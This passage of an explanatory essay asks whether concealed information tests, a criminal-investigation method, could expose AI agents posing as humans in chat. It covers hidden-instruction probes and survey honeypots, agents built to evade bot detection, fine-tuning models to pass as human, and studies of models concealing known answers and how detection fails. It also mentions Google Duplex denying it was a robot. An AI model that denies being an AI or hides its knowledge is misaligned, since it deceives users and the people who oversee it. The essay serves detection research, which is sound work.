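# Can concealed information tests reveal AI agents posing as humans?

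## How a concealed information test works and how it could be turned on an AI

A concealed information test (CIT), called the guilty knowledge test in older literature, is a method of questioning from criminal investigation. Examiners use it to look for signs that someone recognises facts only a guilty person would know. They compare the person's reactions to the true detail with reactions to false details of the same sort, so the test does not depend on a confession or even truthful answers. In an online text chat, a partner who claims to be human may be an AI hiding that fact. Perhaps the right question could reveal it in a similar way.

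The questioner in such a chat has only questions and replies to work with, and cannot see a face or attach a sensor to skin. Ordinary conversation does not seem to help much in telling humans from AI. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), people talked in groups of three, some of which included AI agents, and then judged whether each partner was human or AI. They labelled AI partners human 358 times and AI 217 times, and they labelled human partners AI 245 times. Their sensitivity, which measures how well they could tell the two apart, stayed near zero, the level expected from guessing, whether the agents were supportive or contrary.

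People who suspect that their conversation partner is an AI tend to ask questions. *RealityTest* (2026) classifies these questions, separating direct identity queries ("Are you AI or human?") from questions about the partner's background, feelings and experience. An AI agent that someone has instructed, built or trained to pass as a human, here called an impersonator, can answer both kinds falsely.

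Stanford HAI's *The Shibboleth Rule for Artificial Agents* (2021) proposes making guesswork unnecessary by requiring every autonomous AI to identify itself as one whenever anybody asks. The agent would also have to produce a cryptographic token that encodes a product identifier and, if the agent can learn, a fingerprint of its ownership and training history. The motivating case was Google Duplex, a telephone assistant that said "um" and "uh" and that, in tests by the New York Times in 2019, claimed Irish heritage and denied being a robot. The computer scientist Toby Walsh had suggested a similar rule, "Turing's Red Flag", in 2016. The Stanford paper acknowledges that human callers might fake tokens to escape blame, and that nobody has settled what to do about a person who manages several chatbots at once. The larger difficulty is that a token helps only if the operator complies, and someone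 running a romance scam would leave it out, so the questioner would still need a test that works without the operator's cooperation.

### Recognition, not lying

Suppose a burglar took a diamond ring from a jewellery shop and the police kept that detail out of the news. The examiner asks a suspect what the thief took and reads out five possible answers: a gold watch, a pearl necklace, a diamond ring, a silver bracelet, a pair of emerald earrings. The ring is the critical item. The other four are control items, and they need careful choosing, because a person who knows nothing about the burglary must have no way of telling the ring from the rest. (A diamond ring among four plastic toys would catch anyone's attention.)

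While the suspect listens and replies, sensors record skin conductance, which rises with sweating, and often breathing, heart rate or brain waves as well. The examiner then checks whether the suspect reacted more strongly to the ring than to the controls. One question is weak evidence, since a suspect who knows nothing about the ring will still react most strongly to it about one time in five. So the examiner asks more questions of the same form about other details, such as the way in or the tool that broke the case, and looks for a consistent pattern. Ben-Shakhar (2012), in *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test*, points out that as long as the details have not leaked, the probability that an innocent suspect produces such a pattern depends only on the number of questions and the number of answers to each. The examiner can therefore set the risk of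 implicating an innocent suspect before the test starts. Being able to set this risk in advance is the feature of the CIT most worth keeping in a test for machines, but it is also the most difficult to reproduce.

The usual explanation for the reaction is the orienting response, the body's automatic turning of attention towards something significant. People sweat more, their hearts slow, they breathe less and their pupils widen. This explanation fits the findings that reactions fade with repetition and grow when critical items come up less often. But the heart can stay slow for 15 seconds, while the theory predicts a return to normal within about five. Ben-Shakhar thinks the effort of holding back a response may contribute. Under either explanation, examinees do not choose to react, though they can learn to make the recordings harder to interpret.

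Unlike the CIT, the most common lie detector test, the comparison question test, asks about the accusation directly ("Did you break into the jewellery store on Thursday night?") and looks for bodily signs of lying. But no bodily response is specific to lying, and an honest suspect may also sweat when facing a burglary charge. Most researchers, according to Ben-Shakhar, think this test lacks a scientific foundation, although American police prefer it and only Japan uses the CIT routinely. In a CIT, a strong reaction to the ring suggests only that the suspect knows about it. A shop assistant who saw the empty case would react too, so the reaction alone doesn't establish guilt. In a chat, the equivalent of the lie detector test is to ask "Are you a bot?" and judge how sincere the denial sounds. A CIT would instead look for something that the chat partner recognises but shouldn't if its story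 is true.

Most versions of the test need sensors, but the symptom validity test needs only answers, so an examiner could run it unaltered in a chat window. The examiner repeatedly asks people who deny knowing the critical items to guess them. Those who don't know the items will guess at random, while those who do must avoid the right answers without avoiding them suspiciously often, which is hard because people struggle to produce randomness on purpose. The few studies that Ben-Shakhar reviews found that these guesses improved detection when examiners combined them with bodily measures, but he wanted much more research before anyone relied on them.

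### Where a machine's habits come from

A language model is a program trained on a vast quantity of writing to compute a likely continuation of a text, piece by piece. After this training alone, the model is hard to control. *Are You Human?* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and Mirsky, 2024) describes the next stage, post-training, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions and to favour some kinds of behaviour over others. After post-training, the model tends to refuse certain requests, such as help with a crime. Post-training also instils some habits of honesty. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes a rule from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models never to deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know.

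Whoever deploys a finished model can add a system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of the conversation that the other party normally doesn't see. Gressel and colleagues used one to make several commercial models pose as an Audi salesman called Sam Shiftman, and all of them played the part. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on chosen examples or goals, which changes its habits and not only its instructions. An agent is a model with a framework around it. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in survey-taking agents: the framework gives the model a representation of the web page, the model returns clicks and typing commands, and the framework carries them out in the browser.

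This layering makes a CIT on an AI conceivable. An operator may write a system prompt that describes a 34-year-old nurse from Leeds, but the model also has refusals, knowledge and a readiness to obey instructions from its training, which the operator may not have thought about. Any of these can show in its replies despite the prompt. The analogy with sweat glands is loose, though, because the system prompt exists to shape those replies. Only experiments can show how well a trained habit persists when the prompt contradicts it.

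### Three families of probe

A probe is a question or task given to an unknown partner to find out whether it is an AI. Gressel and colleagues call the use of probes active detection and contrast it with passive detection, which searches finished text for statistical traces of a machine. They expect passive methods to fail as machine prose grows closer to human prose. Probes that resemble a CIT rely on trained refusals and other safety habits, on knowledge or ability that a person would lack, or on planted instructions.

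A refusal probe is a request that safety-trained models tend to decline and that people are expected to treat differently. Some players of *Human or Not?* (2023), an online game of guessing whether one's partner is a bot, came up with such probes on their own, asking for guidance on illegal activities or for offensive language. A harmless version is to ask the partner to type a mild swear word. Like the CIT, the probe relies on a reaction that the examinee did not choose, but it has no control items, and effective ones are hard to add. A questioner could ask for a swear word, a nonsense word and the name of a vegetable, and note whether the partner balks only at the first. But many people would do the same out of politeness. The probe lacks the CIT's protection for innocent examinees, who cannot tell the critical item from the controls, because people recognize the swear word. Researchers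 therefore cannot calculate a refusal probe's false alarm rate in advance and have to measure it on real people.

Some tests resemble a concealed information test in that they look for knowledge the subject would want to hide, in this case knowledge or abilities that an AI has and most people lack. *Bot or Human?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) suggests asking for the capitals of all fifty American states, which GPT-3.5 listed without trouble and most people could not. It also proposes questions that are easy for people and hard for models, such as counting the letter t in a jumbled string, but these detect a defect rather than concealed knowledge, and better models may not have that defect. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) uses the term "reverse shibboleth" for a task that is easy for a language model and nearly impossible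 for most people, such as writing code in the old programming language FORTRAN. An AI posing as a human can evade such direct tests by saying "no idea", just as a burglar asked outright what was in the case could deny knowing.

Players of *Human or Not?* noticed a leak that comes closer to a real CIT. Bots playing characters who spoke only English understood messages in other languages and answered them correctly, while still claiming to know only English. A tester could turn this into a full symptom validity test. After the partner says it reads no Finnish, the tester would show it five Finnish words, ask it to guess which one means "dog", and repeat with new words for thirty rounds. A person without Finnish should be right about one time in five, if the tester has avoided words that resemble English ones. A model that hides its knowledge badly would score well above that, or far below it.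 The design has obvious weaknesses, since a human might quietly consult a dictionary and an agent could call a random number generator, but the tester at least knows the chance level beforehand.

Planted instructions are text hidden in a page or document that a human reader would not see but a machine reader may obey. The organisers of ICML, a machine-learning conference, used them to find out which reviewers were using language models after agreeing not to. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains that, for each submitted paper, the organisers drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid in the PDF an instruction to include both in the review. The chance of drawing any given pair is below one in ten billion. The undrawn phrases act, in effect, as control items, and an honest reviewer cannot tell the drawn pair from the others. This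 satisfies the central condition of the CIT better than any refusal probe can, and it let the organisers put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review under the no-AI rule at 0.0001.

The method is less certain to catch reviewers who did use a model. In trials before the submission deadline, most models followed the hidden text more than 80% of the time, but a reviewer who knows about the text can remove it, and Agarwal and colleagues expected to catch mainly careless copying. They were also looking for people who had handed a task to a model, not for agents holding a conversation.

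Survey researchers use the same idea in what they call honeypot questions. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) recommends hiding text by making it nearly the same colour as the background or placing it behind other page elements, because models often comply with instructions they read. It warns that a browser's reader mode can make this text visible to people, which in a CIT would be equivalent to leaking the critical item to innocent people. There are few places to hide text in a live chat, unless the questioner can get the partner to open a document or a link.

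### Three grades of impersonator

A probe that exposes a careless impersonator may not expose a careful one, so any result has to be interpreted in light of the kind of partner tested.

Grade one is an ordinary model told to act human. Gressel and colleagues tested two versions. The system prompt for the "naive offender" contained only its role, while the prompt for the "robust offender" also gave examples of likely challenges and advice on staying in character. Both are grade one because advice in a prompt doesn't change the model's training.

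Grade two is an agent with software built around it to mimic people. Westwood built a clear example, which answers surveys. Each run starts from a persona with an age, income, education and home state, and keeps a memory of earlier answers so that later ones agree with them. Westwood gave the model one general prompt of about 500 words, with instructions to imitate realistic human limitations. The surrounding software waits for a plausible reading time, moves the mouse as a person would, and types each answer key by key with typos and corrections. The software therefore controls response delay, which examiners can use as a measure when testing human suspects. The nine agents that Rilla and colleagues compared belong at the lower end of this grade. They were publicly available products or combinations of them, with a persona and an instruction to identify as human, and the researchers did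 not optimise them against the detection checks.

Grade three is a model fine-tuned to pass as human. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to do this. The model wrote a reply that a particular user might have written. A larger model, acting as judge, compared it with the user's real reply and rated, from 1 to 7, which was more likely to be the human's. Training reinforced the replies that the judge rated as more likely to be human. The researchers gave no extra reward for ratings above 5, because in early runs the model had learned to look more human to the judge than the humans did. They wanted realistic simulated users for research, not deception, but the method would work just as well for training an impersonator.

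In *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) tried to defeat their own detector. They trained models on people's behaviour in psychological tasks in two ways. One taught the model to predict each human choice. The other added a penalty whenever the pattern over a whole session, such as how often the player switched after a loss, departed from the human average.

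Grade three matters most to the argument because refusal probes and planted instructions both rely on habits that training instilled and more training can presumably remove. Knowledge is different because a fine-tuned model may still know the state capitals and have learned only to deny it more convincingly.

### Direct tests of the format

No published study appears to have given a CIT to an AI posing as a human, by presenting critical and control items in conversation and scoring the difference in its responses. The closest work is *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026), which applies the CIT to a model that hides an answer it knows, for instance to look less capable in a safety evaluation. The model sees a multiple-choice question in which the correct option is the critical item and the wrong options are the controls. Instead of skin conductance, the test measures the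 model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing a reply.

He first takes questions that the model answers correctly when nothing prompts it to hide the answer. For each question, he subtracts the average activations at the wrong options from the activations at the right one, then averages these differences over all the questions. This gives a direction in activation space that represents "recognised as correct". On a new question, the option furthest along that direction counts as the one the model recognises, whatever answer it gives. Across eight models instructed to answer wrongly, the method picked out the concealed answer with an accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87. On questions that the models could not answer, accuracy was 0.28 to 0.40, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing.

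So a language model can have something like an involuntary sign of recognition, but a chat partner can't see it and must rely on the model's outputs, which are less dependable. Dingeto compared detectors by AUC, the chance that a test scores a random target above a random non-target, where 0.5 is guessing. On a model he had trained to hide its answers, a detector using only outward behaviour reached 0.645, against 0.718 for the internal reading. Outward detection fell towards guessing as the model's false answers became more confident. *Seamless Deception* (2026) also works from outputs, training a classifier to tell concealing models from honest ones by the short stories they write. Its subtitle, *Larger Language Models Are Better Knowledge Concealers*, broadly summarises the findings. Training can also suppress the internal sign. When Dingeto trained a model specifically to do this, the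 reading dropped to the level found for questions whose answers the model had never known, although the model could still answer.

Neither study concerns a machine that claims to be a person, so most of the case for or against such a test has to come from related evidence, starting with how often a probe can be wrong before a positive result becomes weak evidence.

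## What the statistics require of a probe

An examiner can set the risk to innocent people in a CIT with a short calculation. Take six questions with five options each, so that an ignorant person's strongest reaction falls on the critical item one time in five. Call that a match, and suppose the examiner flags anyone with four or more matches. The binomial formula then gives the false alarm rate, the share of innocent people whom the test flags:

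15 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8² + 6 × 0.2⁵ × 0.8 + 0.2⁶ ≈ 0.017

The terms are the chances of exactly four, five and six matches, and 15 is the number of ways to choose four questions out of six. So the test flags about 1.7% of innocent people, however nervous they are.

An examiner can change the false positive rate by moving the cutoff. A cutoff of three matches would flag 9.9% of innocent people, and a cutoff of five would flag 0.16%. But a stricter cutoff also misses more guilty people. If a guilty person reacts most strongly to the critical item 70% of the time, a cutoff of four catches 74% of the guilty and a cutoff of five catches 42%.

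The scoring rule matters too. *Trial by Polygraph* (Ben-Shakhar, Bar-Hillel and Kremnitzer, 2002) describes the most widely used one, which comes from David Lykken, the psychologist who introduced the test. A question scores 2 points if the critical item draws the strongest reaction and 1 point if it draws the second strongest, and the examiner flags anyone whose total exceeds the number of questions. With six five-option questions, someone reacting at random has a 7.7% chance of scoring seven or more.

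### How the calculation can fail

The one-in-five figure depends on the control items being as plausible as the right answer. Ben-Shakhar and colleagues give the example of an invented bank theft, where the options for the time of the crime run from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. and the right answer is 2 a.m. An innocent suspect may well think 2 a.m. the most likely time to rob a bank. If the right answers attract ignorant people 30% of the time instead of 20%, the same six questions flag 7% of them, about four times as many as planned.

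Examiners can check for this by showing the options to people who don't know the correct one. *Looking to Deceive* (Milosavljević, Panjevac and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot for an eye-tracking CIT in which 16 students tried to guess which items on a list came from a theft and did no better than chance. But 16 people are too few to distinguish a 20% rate of correct guesses from a 30% rate, which takes about a hundred.

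Matching the foils more closely to the true detail protects innocent suspects but can make guilty ones harder to detect. Geven, Ben-Shakhar and colleagues (2019), in *It's a match!?*, explain that Japanese examiners often ask about the make of a getaway car, not just whether the thief fled by car, because the make is less likely to have leaked. But a thief may not remember the make, and a Citroën stands out less among other cars than a car does among trains and bicycles. They cite an eyewitness experiment in which foil faces that closely resembled the culprit's nearly eliminated the effect.

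The binomial formula also assumes that a match on one question doesn't make a match on another more likely. Suppose the six questions form three pairs. In one pair, the first question asks for the make of the car and the second asks which country the manufacturer comes from, so an innocent person drawn to Honda is also drawn to Japan. Each question still has a one-in-five chance of a match, but matching on two pairs now gives four matches, and the false alarm rate rises to 10.4%. If all six questions are linked in this way, the rate is 20%, the same as for a single question.

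Leaks do the most damage because one newspaper article can reveal all the answers. *The Current and Future Status of the Concealed Information Test* lists media reports and rumours as sources of leaks, and says that repeated interrogation can leave innocent people with false recollections of crime details. If one in ten innocent suspects has learned the details and reacts as the guilty do in the example above, the false alarm rate rises from 1.7% to about 9%.

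### What a flag is worth

Whether a flag is trustworthy depends on the hit rate and the prior odds that the suspicion is right, as well as on the false alarm rate. A flag multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the hit rate divided by the false alarm rate. For people, *Combining Blink, Pupil, and Response Time Measures in a Concealed Knowledge Test* (Seymour, Baker and Gaunt, 2013) cites average rates of 83% hits and 4% false alarms from a meta-analysis, which give a likelihood ratio of about 21.

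Suppose a probe for AIs performed this well and was used in 10,000 chats, 100 of them with AIs. It would flag 83 of the AIs and 396 of the 9,900 people, so only 17% of its flags would be right. A moderator on a forum with so few bots would mostly be accusing people. If half the chats were with AIs, 95% of the flags would be right, and a moderator could trust almost all of them. A pass would still leave considerable doubt, because about 15% of the partners who passed would be AIs.

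For 95% of flags to be correct when one partner in a hundred is an AI, the likelihood ratio would have to be about 1,900. At the same hit rate, that allows a false alarm for only one person in 2,300. Asking again helps if the errors are independent. Requiring flags from two such probes would make 81% of the accusations correct but catch only 69% of the AIs. If the same people fail both probes, the second adds nothing.

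AUC, the chance that a random target outscores a random non-target, is also the area under a curve that plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate as the cutoff moves from strict to lenient. Studies of people tend to report an effect size instead, usually *d*, the distance between the average scores of the two groups in units of the spread within each group. Ben-Shakhar cites an average *d* of 1.55 for skin conductance in laboratory studies. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, the difference between a random guilty and a random innocent score has mean *d* and standard deviation √2, so

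AUC = Φ(d/√2) = Φ(1.10) ≈ 0.86

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value.

Under the same bell-curve assumption, a test with an AUC of 0.86 (a *d* of 1.55) and a cutoff that allows 4% false alarms catches only 42% of the guilty, compared with the 83% above. Catching 83% would take a *d* of about 2.7. The figures may differ because the averages cover different mixes of studies or because the scores don't follow bell curves. Anyone using a probe in a setting with few AIs needs its hit rate at a very low false alarm rate, which the AUC doesn't give.

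### The missing controls

A nervous person may sweat at every option in a CIT, but comparison with the controls cancels this out. Lykken made this argument for the test, as Ben-Shakhar and colleagues recount. A refusal probe has no controls to cancel out ordinary reluctance.

Asking for six rude things instead of one does not solve the problem, because a person's refusals can share a cause, such as squeamishness, and so are not independent. Suppose a quarter of people are squeamish and refuse 65% of such requests, while the rest refuse 5%. The average refusal rate is then 20%, the same as the chance of a match in the CIT example. If refusals were independent, flagging anyone who refused at least four of six requests would produce 1.7% false alarms. In this population it would produce 16%, almost all of them squeamish people.

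Proper controls would require a set of requests that look alike to a person but not to a model. Song lyrics may provide one, because only some are under copyright. The questioner could ask the partner to type the first four lines of five Christmas songs: "Jingle Bells", "Deck the Halls", "Silent Night", "Joy to the World" and "Rudolph the Red-Nosed Reindeer". Rudolph dates from 1949 and is still in copyright, while the others are more than a century old. Few people who can sing all five know or care which is copyrighted, but a model trained not to reproduce copyrighted lyrics should refuse only Rudolph. Someone who finds the request tedious will ignore all five or stop after two, which counts as no result. More sets could use "Frosty the Snowman" or "White Christmas" as the critical item among other old carols, with the order shuffled each time.

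The set is harmless, and the score would be how often the partner leaves out or paraphrases the critical song and no other. It would still need a pilot on people. Someone who learned carols in church might know every control and none of the modern songs, and would then fail set after set, so the pilot would have to examine whole sessions as well as single songs. Matching the songs more closely by age would help, but the model might then fail to recognize which one is in copyright, much as the eyewitnesses failed to pick out the culprit among similar faces. The set can also expose only a model that has the habit of avoiding quoting copyrighted lyrics, and an impersonator that refuses to give any lyrics at all would pass.

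### An answer is a chosen output

Good control items limit false positives, but they do not make a guilty examinee react. An AI impersonator also has far more control over its replies than a suspect has over sweating.

The eye-tracking study by Milosavljević and colleagues suggests what happens when examinees can control the measure. One group of 25 students stole an envelope from a professor's office as a mock crime, another 25 read the details of the theft in a newspaper article, and the remaining 25 knew nothing specific. All of them then looked at sets of four pictures, and some sets included an object from the theft. The article readers, who were told to respond naturally, looked longer at those objects, and the best classifiers distinguished them from the uninformed group with 92% accuracy. The thieves were told to avoid detection, but not how. The best classifier distinguished them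 from the uninformed group with only 66% accuracy, catching 56% of the thieves, and the result was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The thieves and the article readers also learned the details in different ways, so concealment may not explain the whole difference. Still, untrained people seem to have hidden most of what their eyes would otherwise have revealed, and people can control their words more easily than their eyes.

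Answers can reveal hidden knowledge if they form a pattern that ignorance would not produce. *Effectiveness of the forced-choice coin test for detecting malingering* describes a man who pretended during a forensic psychiatric examination that he could not add up coins. Each question had two possible answers, and he chose the wrong one ten times in a row. Someone who really could not add would do that once in 1,024 attempts. The Finnish vocabulary test from the previous section works the same way. A partner who was guessing among five options would miss the right word in all thirty rounds about 0.1% of the time. Both tests catch only clumsy concealment, because an examinee who manages to answer at random will look ignorant.

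Timing might offer a side channel, a signal separate from the content of the reply. Seymour and colleagues had people study a set of faces and then deny knowing them. Participants took an average of 1,086 milliseconds to deny knowing a familiar face and 740 to deny knowing an unfamiliar one. Other faces required a truthful "yes", so nobody could press "no" every time without looking.

Recognition may not slow an AI in the same way. A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each piece of text it writes, whatever the text is about. But a model that reasons privately before replying may reason for longer when a question threatens its cover story. A questioner could look for longer delays on critical than on control items, though network traffic and server load add noise. Software like that around Westwood's survey agent can also hold each reply until a plausible time has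 passed, which would remove the signal. Timing is therefore most likely to expose an operator who has not thought to disguise it.

### Reading a model from the inside

A model's activations are closer to skin conductance, because the operator's instructions do not directly set them. The recognition signal that Dingeto measured was strongest in the middle layers, where layers are the successive stages through which a model processes text. In the model he examined most closely, he could identify the concealed answer with an accuracy of 0.85 at layer 24 of 43. In the last layers, just before the output, accuracy fell back towards the level for questions that the model could not answer. The model also used the signal. When he added it to a wrong option, the model chose that option 19% of the time, compared with 0.5% when he added random signals.

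To take such a reading, a questioner would need the model's weights and a machine to run them on. Dingeto's method for flagging concealment also requires a copy of the model from before it was trained to conceal.

Even with full access, how an examiner asks can affect what the test finds. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One gave advice suited to a female user but claimed to have no information about the user's gender. Reading the activations helped a second model, acting as auditor, to guess the secrets. It helped less when the auditor had asked for the secret directly, because a model can refuse such a question without recalling the secret, which then doesn't appear in its activations. This favors the CIT format, which presents the critical item to the examinee.

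The most effective techniques in that study relied on the model's text output rather than its activations. The researchers either wrote the opening words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue, or had it write the user's next message, where its training in secrecy seemed to have less effect. On two of the three kinds of model, these methods let the auditor find the secret more than 90% of the time. Someone chatting with an impersonator can't use them either, because the operator controls what goes into the model's side of the conversation.

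That leaves the text. In *Seamless Deception*, a classifier judged stories unrelated to the hidden topics. When models of around eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) were instructed to hide a topic, the classifier sometimes detected the concealment. With models above 70 billion parameters, including GPT-4 and GPT-5, it gave every story the same label and did no better than chance.

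Models fine-tuned to conceal were much easier to catch, with accuracy above 95%, because the training had made their prose repetitive and less fluent. That training did nothing to keep the prose natural, but anyone training an impersonator would reward natural prose, so fine-tuned impersonators may be harder to catch than these models.

### When human and machine replies converge

Every detector that works from text also has a mathematical limit, which depends on the total variation distance between human and machine writing. This distance is the largest difference, across all possible sets of texts, between the probability that a human text falls in the set and the probability that a machine text does. It is 0 if human and machine texts have the same distribution and 1 if the two sources never produce the same text.

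Whatever rule a detector uses, the texts that it flags form such a set. Its hit rate therefore cannot exceed its false alarm rate by more than the total variation distance. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, apply this at every cutoff and add up the area under the resulting curve, which gives

AUC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

where TV is the distance. At a distance of 0.5 the best possible AUC is about 0.88, at 0.2 it is 0.68, and at 0.1 it is just under 0.6. A probe with 83% hits and 4% false alarms needs a distance of at least 0.79.

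Sadasivan and colleagues argue that the distance between human and model writing shrinks as models improve. This distance is extremely hard to measure for real text, so they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of groups instead of words. By this crude measure, larger versions of GPT-2, an early language model, came closer to human writing than smaller ones. The theorem holds for any two sources of text, so it also applies to a model trained to imitate a particular group of people.

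In reply, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that a detector can judge many texts together. If the samples are independent, the distance between two collections of texts approaches 1 as the collections grow, even when single texts are hard to tell apart. The number of samples needed for a given AUC grows with 1/δ², where δ is the distance for one sample.

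Suppose people use a contraction in 45% of their replies and an AI in 55%. One reply would barely help tell them apart, but about 80 independent replies would give an AUC of 0.9. If the gap were half as wide, reaching that AUC would take about 330. In one experiment with GPT-2 text, a simple classifier's AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it was given two passages from the same source instead of one.

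The replies in a conversation are not independent, however. Chakraborty and colleagues prove in a second theorem that when samples are related, the number of samples required rises with the size of each related group and the strength of the relation. The paired CIT questions have the same problem, and a chat of twenty messages on one subject may contain much less evidence than twenty separate samples.

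People also differ from one another, which limits the reply further. The basic calculation treats each message as an independent sample of human writing in general, but all the messages in a chat come from one person, who may use contractions constantly or never. A long transcript shows how this partner writes, but the tester must still judge whether that way of writing is more common among people or AIs. If each agent consistently resembles some real person, and its operator varies the personas as much as people vary, more messages will not help distinguish agents from people.

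Someone asking questions has an advantage over someone classifying finished text, because the distance between human and AI replies depends on the question. Replies to "how was your weekend?" may differ very little between people and a good impersonator. Most models usually included the phrases hidden in the ICML manuscripts, and an honest reviewer practically never would, so the distance there was around 0.8 or more. A questioner can therefore search for requests that people and AI agents still answer very differently, but the operator can search for the same requests and train the difference away.

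## Trials of the test on people

Psychologists have tried the CIT on thousands of people since the 1950s. Most were volunteers who had committed a pretend crime and had little to lose if the test caught them. The volunteers' results show how well the test detects recognition under good conditions. A few studies of real suspects suggest how much of that accuracy remains in police work.

### Lykken's two experiments

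Lykken published his first trial, with 49 male college students, in 1959 as *The GSR in the Detection of Guilt* (reprinted in the American Polygraph Association's journal, 1978). GSR, or galvanic skin response, is an older name for the skin conductance reaction. Some students acted out a murder in which they lost a hand of poker to an assistant in an office, pretended to kill him while he looked out of the window, and hid the weapon in a desk drawer. Others acted out a theft in which they waited for a woman to leave her office, erased their own name from her desk calendar, took an object such as a watch, and hid it in a locker. Thirteen students acted out both crimes and twelve acted out neither.

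An examiner who did not know what each student had done then asked six questions about each crime, such as which drawer the murderer had used. The students sat blindfolded and said nothing, and Lykken gave them a few electric shocks to make the interrogation more stressful. Under the scoring rule described in the previous section, a total of seven or more counted as guilty. The rule correctly flagged the student in 44 of the 50 interrogations about a crime the student had committed (88%), and flagged nobody in the 48 about a crime the student had not committed.

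Luck was probably one reason the test cleared every innocent student. At the 7.7% rate given earlier for random reactions, Lykken should have expected three or four false alarms. Another possible reason is that many people react most strongly to the first item in any list. If the critical item seldom came first, innocent students would have been less likely to react most strongly to it.

In his next experiment, a 1960 study also reprinted by the American Polygraph Association (1978), Lykken put a dummy answer first in every list to absorb that first reaction. Twenty people, including medical students, psychiatrists and secretaries, answered 25 questions about themselves, such as their mother's first name. Lykken mixed each person's answers with those of four others and tried to work out, from skin conductance alone, which of the five sets belonged to the person being tested. He succeeded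 all 20 times, even though he had coached the participants and offered them $10 to beat the test. On average, a wrong set scored 44% as high as the right one, and the closest wrong set reached 86%.

The list included a set of answers for everyone in this experiment. The result shows that 25 questions can pick out the right person from five candidates, but it doesn't show how often the method would flag someone whose details were absent. Similarly, a probe for AIs might reliably tell which of five known models wrote a reply but misjudge one written by a person.

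### Pooling the laboratory studies

*The validity of psychophysiological detection of information with the Guilty Knowledge Test* (Ben-Shakhar and Elaad, 2003) combined 80 laboratory studies of skin conductance. Seymour and colleagues attribute the average rates of 83% hits and 4% false alarms to this meta-analysis. These rates are best treated as rough because a study can raise or lower both by moving its cutoff, which is why Ben-Shakhar and Elaad preferred to compare studies by *d*.

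The average *d* was 1.55, but it varied a lot with the material. Studies in which people memorised a playing card or a code word averaged between 1.1 and 1.4. Those using personal details, such as the examinee's name, averaged 1.58, and mock-crime studies averaged 2.09. Tests with at least five questions averaged 2.35, compared with 1.29 for shorter ones. People who had an incentive or instructions to avoid detection were easier to detect than people who had neither (1.84 against 1.36). Mock-crime studies also tend to ask more questions and motivate their participants more, so it is hard to say how much each factor contributes.

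Ben-Shakhar and Elaad also picked out ten mock-crime conditions that combined all the favourable features, and these had an average *d* of 3.12. That average depends heavily on three of the conditions, with 60 participants in total, in which the test classified everyone correctly. A perfect result has no finite *d*, so the analysts assumed error rates of half a percent, which gives a *d* of 5.15. Without those three conditions, the weighted average drops to about 2.4, which is still a very large effect.

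A 2014 meta-analysis found an average *d* of 1.55 for skin conductance, 1.11 for changes in breathing, 0.89 for slowing of the heart and 1.89 for the P300, a rise in voltage at the scalp roughly 300 to 800 milliseconds after something significant appears. Knappe, Ullsperger and Kirschner updated the P300 figure with 54 results in *Decoding deception with the P300* (2025) and got a lower average, 1.59. Leaving out conditions in which people tried to beat the test raised it only to 1.67. They estimated that the true effect in a new study could lie between 0.31 and 2.87.

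The P300 effect was 1.11 for mock crimes and 1.95 for personal details, whereas the skin conductance effect was larger for mock crimes. The mock-crime figure for P300 is probably more relevant to police work, since a burglar is unlikely to know the details of a burglary as well as his own name.

In 23 of the 54 results, the researchers tested no innocent people. Researchers without an innocent group often simulate one by drawing random numbers, which assumes that someone without the concealed knowledge cannot tell the critical item from the controls. But a real innocent person might find one item more plausible than another, such as 2 a.m. rather than 10 p.m. as the time of a bank robbery. *Dispersion matters* pools studies of response times and includes only those that tested both truth-tellers and liars and had data available for every trial.

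### Response times and less typical examinees

A computer can measure response times without sensors by recording when someone presses a key. Seymour and colleagues describe an early experiment in which people denied recognising phrases from a mock crime and had one second to answer each time. Comparing each person's response times for crime phrases and unfamiliar phrases identified 93% of those with guilty knowledge, with no false alarms.

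Hurried people also make mistakes. The later experiment with faces gave participants three seconds to answer. Those who had to deny knowing a familiar face did so correctly only 69% of the time, compared with 98% for unfamiliar faces. Errors are useful to a questioner in a chat because they appear in the answer itself, so software that disguises delays by holding back replies can't hide them.

Most of these participants were students. In *Validity of the Reaction Time Concealed Information Test in a Prison Sample*, Suchotzki, Kakavand and Gamer (2019) tried the response-time version on 27 prisoners and 25 comparable people outside prison, using an imaginary crime. The effects on speed and errors ranged from medium to very large, so the method also works on people who are not undergraduates.

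Bodily measures may be less robust. *The effect of age-related decline in physiological activity on the concealed information test* (2026) reports no reliable difference in breathing among 28 participants. Nine showed no skin response in at least one condition, and the effect size for the other 19 was only *d* = 0.63. Averages from young, healthy volunteers may therefore be a poor guide to an individual suspect.

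### Attention or self-control?

The reactions may come from orienting, from inhibition (the effort of holding back a response) or from both. Removing the need to lie is one way to separate the two causes.

For response times, klein Selle, Or and colleagues (2023) ran such a comparison with 292 people in *The role of response conflict in concealed information detection with reaction times*. The buttons read "familiar" and "unfamiliar" in the usual version, and "city" and "name" in the other. Someone who presses "city" for a familiar city is telling the truth, so any remaining delay cannot come from denying that the city is familiar.

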